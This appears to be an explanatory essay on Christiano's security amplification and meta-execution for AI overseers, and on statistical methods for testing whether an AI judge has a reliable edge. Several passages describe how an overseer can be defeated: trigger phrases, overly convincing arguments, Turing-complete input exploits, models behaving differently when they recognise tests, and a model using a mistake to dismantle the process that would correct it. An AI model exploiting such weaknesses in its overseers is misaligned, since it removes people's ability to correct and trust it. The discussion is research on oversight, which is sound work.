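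Most copies see messages that other copies wrote. The attacker controls the original input, but the copies choose how to split and describe it, and they try not to write anything that might make the next reader fail. Christiano hopes this makes a successful attack take more work.

### The magic phrase

Suppose the judge fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". The defence can't rely on the amplified system discovering the phrase and then avoiding it, because it has to work against attackers who know weaknesses that the defender doesn't.

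Under meta-execution, a copy receives "the string with list of characters [x]" and splits it into words. Other copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. More copies then build the meaning from nested statements, such as "[x] satisfies property [y]", where [y] points to "does not satisfy the property [z]" and [z] points to an activity. The system can arrive at the sentence's meaning without any copy reading the sentence.

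The phrase might still turn up later, when a copy happens to write it in its own message. The copies can make this hard for an attacker to arrange by choosing their wording partly at random. The attacker must then create a situation in which the copies are likely to write one specific, unusual phrase despite this randomness. If the phrase is as common as "one more", the method can't help, because the judge was too insecure to begin with.

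If a computation produces 1,000 sentences and each has a one in 100,000 chance of containing the phrase, the system still fails about 1% of the time. But these failures are random, so reliability amplification can reduce them, which it couldn't do when the attack worked every time.

Reading a thousand-word message one word at a time would be very slow. Repeating the amplification spreads the work across rounds, since one round can split a message into sentences and another can split sentences into words.

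### An argument that is too convincing

Handling words carefully doesn't protect a judge from a bad argument that it finds convincing. Somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument, and a system much smarter than the judge might be able to write a convincing one for almost any conclusion.

The copies would therefore have to evaluate arguments abstractly as well. One of them might ask "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and work out how to answer without opening all three. Christiano counts an argument as unreasonably convincing if the judge would not think it should have been convinced after seeing a full account of how that happened.

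If the judge looks at such an account and still agrees, either one of the steps was wrong, in which case further amplification can split that step up, or the account itself misled the judge. The second possibility worries Christiano more, because an argument might convince the judge, convince it again when it reviews how it was convinced, and so on at every level. He calls this a fixed point. It would obstruct the whole scheme, because attacking the judge could never be harder than finding the fixed point. If finding it took 10¹² attempts, and the difficulty of attacking the judge started at 10⁸ attempts and doubled with every amplification step, the judge would stop improving after 14 steps.

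Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument like this. He also wasn't sure that it would count as a flaw, since a judge who still agrees after every review seems to agree for reasons it endorses. That reply is fair for questions about what the judge values, but weak for questions with a right answer. If every copy has the same false belief, the belief survives any number of reviews, even without a clever attacker.

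He addressed a related problem, in which the judge has a faulty intuition that it can't break down further, partly by asking the question again with many details changed at random. This may work when quirks of wording cause the error, but the models in the study of financial questions often kept their wrong answers after such rewording.

### Secure parts and an insecure whole

Christiano wrote in a later note on the proposal that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear to him that meta-execution can't work on its own. He didn't explain why, but he had already awarded Eric Langlois $3,000 for a strong objection about security amplification. The money came from the $10,000 he offered in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

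Langlois pointed out that meta-execution is Turing complete, so it can carry out any computation a computer can. One pointer could hold a program's memory and another its current position. A particular set of copies might not be able to do this, but systems tend to become Turing complete by accident. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker with slight control over the order in which existing code runs can piece together any program from it. An input to meta-execution could similarly make the system run an attacker's program, even though each copy saw only a harmless fragment and responded sensibly.

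William Saunders added that one might accept this and hope that such inputs are hard to find. But if each copy sees only fragments, the system is also worse at noticing an attack, so making each copy more secure may not make the whole system more secure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general objection in a 2018 critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that if good people each operate one part of a machine and none of them understands what it is computing, their goodness has no effect on what it does. Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies can carry out a harmful search together, but replied that harm comes from specific optimization pressures. He hoped to avoid those pressures both inside the copies and in the way they are combined, and he wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment.

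He had given an example of how easily this goes wrong. One copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look harmless, but the system is now pursuing a fixed description and has no reason to let the user correct it.

Interest in the proposal has faded. A LessWrong reader who searched the site for security amplification and meta-execution found one passing reference in three years, and asked why. Another reader replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily behave well as a whole. Yudkowsky raised the same objection, and nobody has published the experiment that would answer it.

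### Questions simple enough to be safe

In a follow-up, Christiano tried to say exactly what splitting a question achieves. He lets µ(Q) be the probability of getting question Q when questions are chosen at random by any strategy that isn't malicious. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so a question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. He defines the complexity of a distribution η as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)). A distribution with complexity k gives no question more than 2^k times its weight under µ, which is the same as being smooth with κ = 2^−k.

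Suppose that the simplest attack on one person has complexity k_A, and that people can split any question above some lower complexity k₀ into simpler ones. A group of copies of that person can then answer questions more complex than k_A while each copy sees only questions simpler than k_A, which are safe. The simplest attack on the group is harder to find than the simplest attack on one person, and building groups out of groups increases the difficulty again.

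Splitting makes questions simpler because many questions share the same parts. "When did [a] happen?" might come up both in asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression and in asking whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu. Half the time, µ picks a random question and then a random part of it. If 64 equally likely questions all lead to the same part, and each splits into 16 parts, µ is at least 64/32 = 2 times as likely to draw that part as any one of the questions, so the part is at least one bit simpler. Christiano was sure that this isn't the right definition of complexity, and he left the analysis unfinished.

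A group is less competent when no member sees the whole input. Someone who knows French can translate a sentence but can't explain most of what they know, so a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence translates worse. After enough rounds, the group may be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and describes an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of it could still learn whatever they need from outside sources.

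Dai argued that the same loss affects the skills that keep the system safe. Noticing that a request is ambiguous, or that a plan would take control away from the user, also depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. An overseer that learns only from small pieces will be too literal, and one that learns from larger pieces can be attacked again. Christiano gave this criticism the largest share of the prize, $5,000. In reply to a similar point, he said that misreading a request is a failure of competence, and that the overseer only has to avoid actively working against correction. Boosting would need the overseer to judge correctly, which is a much higher standard.

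### Retraining on whatever comes next

Even perfect security amplification would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. The trained model may have others of its own, which Christiano assumes can be addressed by retraining on new inputs whenever the inputs change, until the model converges. He thinks the evidence so far is consistent with neural networks behaving as if their training met an online regret bound.

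Online learning concerns a sequence of T cases in any order, with no assumption about where they come from. The model answers each case and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in some comparison class. One typical bound, for a learner that sees only the loss of the answer it gave, is

regret ≤ 2√(d·T·ln n),

where n is the number of models in the class and d is the number of possible answers. With two answers and a million models, the regret after a million cases is at most about 10,500, or 1.05% of the cases. After 100 million cases it is at most about 105,000, or 0.1%. Nobody has proved such a bound for neural networks in practice, and Christiano doesn't claim that anyone has.

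Like the weak learning assumption, this assumption covers changing distributions, but it requires less. A weak learner must beat chance on each new distribution as soon as boosting produces it, whereas this model may do badly at first if its average performance catches up. The bound is useful only if some model in the class does well on the whole sequence.

A bound on the average loss can still allow a few disasters. In the example, it allows 10,500 extra mistakes in a million cases, whichever cases they are. If the model uses one of those mistakes to dismantle the process that would have corrected it, training can't continue. Giving a disaster a loss of a million instead of 1 doesn't help, because that makes the bound a million times larger too. A good record doesn't protect against disasters either. As Dai pointed out, a model that has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than the bound allows could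 get the next 1,000 cases wrong without violating it.

Christiano therefore wants the model never to fail catastrophically, even in the laboratory, and he hopes to get this worst-case guarantee from an average-case one. About half of the overseer's training tasks would ask it to show whether the current model is safe, for instance by searching for an input on which it behaves badly. If the overseer fails at 10% of these searches, 10% of the tests are wasted, which is far less serious than the model failing on 10% of its inputs. He would handle Dai's run of 1,000 mistakes by repeating the search 1,001 times.

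The search works only if the overseer can recognize bad behaviour. Dai also doubted that it could, because some disasters will look harmless to a human judge and to any red team that learned from one. If the overseer approves a certain kind of harmful output every time, all 1,001 searches will miss it.

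## How could one test whether a given overseer has a usable edge?

Someone with trusted labels for m cases can test an overseer by boosting it. On each round, they weight the cases as AdaBoost prescribes, ask the overseer for a new way of judging them, and measure its weighted error. If the edge is at least γ on every round, the training-error bound falls below 1/m after more than ln(m)/(2γ²) rounds, so the weighted vote of its judgments is right on all m cases. With m = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, this takes 461 rounds. Otherwise, the run reaches a distribution on which the overseer's edge is below γ, and the cases with the most weight show where it does poorly.

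The tester has to collect each label only once, and 10,000 labels take 2,000 hours at the twelve minutes per label that Peng and colleagues needed. The overseer has to give 4.6 million verdicts over the 461 rounds, which is feasible for an AI system but not for human reviewers.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

A pass also guarantees an edge on reweightings of the m cases that the run never reached. If the vote's smallest margin on those cases is θ, then for every distribution over them, some rule in the vote has an edge of at least θ/2, by the averaging argument from the minimax proof. In the earlier run with ten examples, the smallest margin is about 0.18, so for any reweighting of the ten, at least one of the three rules has an edge of at least 0.088.

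A failure is harder to interpret, because a weak learner may need several tries, as GPT-3 did with its summaries. If an overseer succeeds on at least one call in ten, it will fail 29 times in a row less than 5% of the time. If it can only choose from a fixed set of prompts, such as 200, the tester can try them all. If none of them has an edge of γ on the final distribution, no vote among them has a margin of 2γ on every case.

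The final distribution does not always isolate the failures. *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (Telgarsky, 2011) defines the "hard core" as the largest set of cases that can have weight in a distribution on which every rule has error exactly 1/2. If reversed rules also count as rules, weak learning is possible exactly when the hard core is empty. In Noarov and Roth's construction, two rules are both right on 900 cases and split the other 100 between them. Those 100 cases are the hard core, so boosting finds them. In the four-input example, the hard core is all four inputs, although the vote is right on three of them, so the tester should also check which cases the vote gets wrong.

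A description of the overseer's failures is more useful than a list of them, because the tester can collect new cases that fit the description. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), for example, starts with 931 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on mobile devices, selects those that at least four of five judging methods get wrong, and sorts them into seven categories by cause.

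### From the labelled cases to new ones

An overseer can pass the boosting test by memorizing the labelled cases. Larsen and Ritzert prove that the number of labelled examples needed for low error on new cases from the same source is proportional to

d/(εγ²) + ln(1/δ)/ε,

where ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Their lower bound shows that no method can always succeed with fewer examples, apart from a constant factor.

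An overseer that chooses among 1,024 fixed prompts has a VC dimension of at most 10, because labelling 11 inputs in every possible way takes 2,048 rules. With an acceptable error of 1%, the first term is 100,000 for an edge of 0.1 and 10 million for an edge of 0.01. These are rough orders of magnitude because of the constant factor.

Checking a finished vote takes much less work. If the vote is right on all 299 fresh cases drawn at random from the natural distribution, its error on that distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence.

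### How many labels a slice needs

A slice is the subset of cases that fit some description, such as contracts written in French. If a tester draws n independent random cases from a slice, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).

If an overseer scores 60% on 150 cases, its true accuracy could be 50% or less only if the measurement were at least 0.1 too high. The probability of such an error is at most exp(−3), or about 5%. To check k slices at once, the tester has to keep k·exp(−2nt²) below 5%, where n is the number of cases from each slice and t is the size of the error (0.1 in this example). The table shows how large n has to be.

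| Slices checked at once | Measured accuracy 60% | Measured accuracy 55% | Measured accuracy 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 600 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 380 | 1,520 | 38,000 |
| 1 million | 840 | 3,360 | 84,000 |

Checking a million slices takes fewer than six times as many cases per slice as checking one. The size of the edge matters much more, since detecting an edge of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many cases as detecting an edge of 0.1.

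If the tester can't identify a slice's cases before labelling them, most of the labels go to cases outside it. For a slice containing 5% of the data, getting 150 cases takes about 3,000 labels, or 600 hours at the same rate. For a slice containing 0.1%, it takes 150,000 labels.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative sample size. For a single slice with a measured accuracy of 60%, an exact binomial calculation requires only about 80 cases. But an overseer whose true accuracy is 60% will score below 60% about half the time. To give it a 95% chance of passing, the tester needs about 600 cases and a pass mark of 55%.

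The inequality also applies to repeated runs of a fixed AI judge on one case. If the judge is right in 60% of runs on each of 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 610 runs per case, but only one label per case, to show that p(x) is above 1/2 on every case.

### Recent evaluations by slice

Some recent evaluations of AI judges report accuracy separately for different kinds of cases, but often with too few cases of each kind to show whether a judge has an edge. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers, one of which contained a planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on 139 hard pairs, at 76.3%. On the 30 pairs in which the worse answer left out an important qualification, it was right 36.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 23% to 52%.

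This interval doesn't rule out chance performance. The same result on about 85 pairs would rule it out under Hoeffding's inequality. Five of the seven judges scored between 33% and 39% on these pairs, which makes a shared weakness more likely, but all five could have had trouble with the same few unusual pairs.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a similar gap at a higher level of accuracy. GLM-5.3 was right on 96.7% of all cases but on only 62.3% of the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous cases made up about 8% of the total and accounted for 106 of the model's 121 errors. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a model that scores answers had an average accuracy of 80.3%, but 71.0% in its weakest categories. Accuracy on the ambiguous cases and in the weakest categories was above one half, but either average could hide a smaller group of cases on which the judge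 does worse than chance.

### Searching for the worst slice

A tester who doesn't know which slices to check can estimate the accuracy on the worst one. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every subpopulation that contains at least a share α of the data. These are the smooth distributions with κ = α. The worst accuracy over all of them is the average accuracy on the hardest share α of the inputs. The paper's certificate of robustness is the smallest α for which this accuracy is still acceptable. For the judge in the 94/6 example, the certificate is 10% if accuracy must be above 50%.

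A single verdict doesn't reveal p(x), the judge's accuracy on input x. Suppose a judge is right 90.5% of the time on every input. After one run per case, about 9.5% of the verdicts are wrong. A tester who combined these cases with an equal number of correct ones would have a slice with 50% accuracy that contained 19% of the data, although the judge has no weak slice. Li, Namkoong and Xia avoid this by using part of the data to predict errors from chosen attributes of the input. They use the rest to estimate the average error on the worst slice, with a correction for mistakes in the predictions. If the attributes leave out whatever makes a case hard, the estimate is too optimistic. With an AI judge, the tester can also estimate p(x) by running the judge many times on the same input.

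Finding the slices where an overseer does badly is a learning problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that searching for groups a classifier treats unfairly is equivalent to weak learning in the agnostic setting, where none of the available rules has to be perfect. The search is therefore computationally hard in the worst case, though practical shortcuts often work. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) trains a learner to predict a classifier's errors from a small sample. The same method could find these slices, but only if the learner has an edge at predicting the overseer's errors.

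An unsuccessful search may therefore mean only that the searcher was weak. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) points out that one existing approach treats such a failure as proof that a classifier is fair. It also explains that boosting can't always strengthen the search, because some search methods have guarantees only for particular distributions, and reweighting the data can invalidate those guarantees.

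*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to check a collection of slices the tester has chosen all at once, even if there are infinitely many. The method repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how far the measured results can stray from the truth, and it can both flag bad slices and certify good ones.

### Slices chosen after seeing the results

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the tester chooses the slices and rules before seeing the scores. Suppose 1,000 rules each answer 4,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. A tester who keeps the rules that scored above 50% and takes their majority vote will measure about 61% accuracy on the same questions, but the vote will be right only about half the time on new ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tried this attack on a simulated machine learning competition. The combined guesses scored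 well on the 4,000 labels used for selection but stayed at chance on 8,000 new ones.

Their remedy for competitions is to report a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so that many entries can safely be scored on the same labels. A tester can also look for weak slices in one set of cases and check them in another. In a similar comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11.3 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at spotting omissions among pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. On the 30 omission pairs built without using the judges' errors, Haiku was 3.4 points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

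### Wrong labels, new inputs and changing overseers

Unreliable labels limit what a test can show. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports mostly negative results for a product of the author's company, Squoosh, in which an AI judge predicts which of two versions of a web page won a real trial with visitors. About 44% of the recorded winners came from trials without a statistically significant difference. The judge's Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.141 on all the labels and 0.108 on the significant ones, where it was not clearly above chance.

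Dooskin suggests that the judge and the people who compiled the collection share folk wisdom about web design. The difference between the two scores is too small to establish this. But if labellers and an overseer make the same mistake, it will count as a success in the test.

A test result also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 73.1% of the time. On a version with added features known to bias judges, it was right only 29.7% of the time, according to Li, Liu and colleagues. A test on only the ordinary pairs would have shown a large edge.

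The overseer must also behave the same way in use as in the test. Updating a model can change its p(x) on any input, so the old results can't be relied on. A human reviewer may take more care with a case that is obviously a test, and a model that can recognize tests may answer them differently too. The tester can reduce this problem by mixing labelled cases into the overseer's ordinary work without identifying them as tests, but only if they look like the other cases.

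### Abstaining on uncertain cases

An overseer that lacks an edge on some inputs may still be useful if it can decline to judge them. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge accepts its verdict if it is confident, looks up evidence if it is not, and passes the case to a human if it is still unsure. The method sets the confidence thresholds using labelled cases, which guarantees a limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), a judge choosing among several answers first gives a shortlist that very probably contains the one a human would prefer, and picks a single answer only when the evidence is strong enough.

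Suppose the judge in the 94/6 example runs 25 times on each input and gives a verdict only if at least 23 runs agree. It then gives a verdict on about 83% of inputs, and 0.7% of its verdicts are wrong, compared with 6% when it never abstains. But nearly all of its verdicts on hard inputs are wrong, so it still has no edge on a distribution of only hard inputs.

The gain comes from disagreement among the runs on hard inputs. If the judge were wrong every time on these inputs, all 25 runs would agree, so it would abstain only on easy inputs and the error rate among its verdicts would rise to 6.8%.

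Agreement among an overseer's repeated runs can be misleading, as Dooskin's judge shows. The judge gave a verdict only when its panel of repeated runs was unanimous, and on the 31 trials where two separate panels were both unanimous, they always agreed. Its kappa was 0.349 on the data used to develop the unanimity rule, but −0.10 on the 33 verdicts it gave in 109 new trials. It was right on 75.8% of those verdicts, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 93.9%. Dooskin estimates that a conclusive test would take 140 to 180 verdicts.

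### Limiting the domain or the promise

One can also limit an overseer to a domain where it has an edge, but the domain has to be defined by something visible beforehand, such as the language or length of a document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 80.8% of the hard pairs with a made-up fact, but nobody can restrict it to those pairs, because the type of error is unknown until somebody has judged the answers.

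The remaining option is to guarantee an edge only on slices above a certain size. In the 94/6 example, a single run of the judge is 72.5% accurate on the worst slice containing 20% of the data and 65% accurate on the worst slice containing 15%. One could therefore guarantee an edge of 0.15 on every slice containing at least 15% of the data.

Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the smallest group that matters. For a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest using the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5% of their data. The judge's worst accuracy on a group of that size is 20%.
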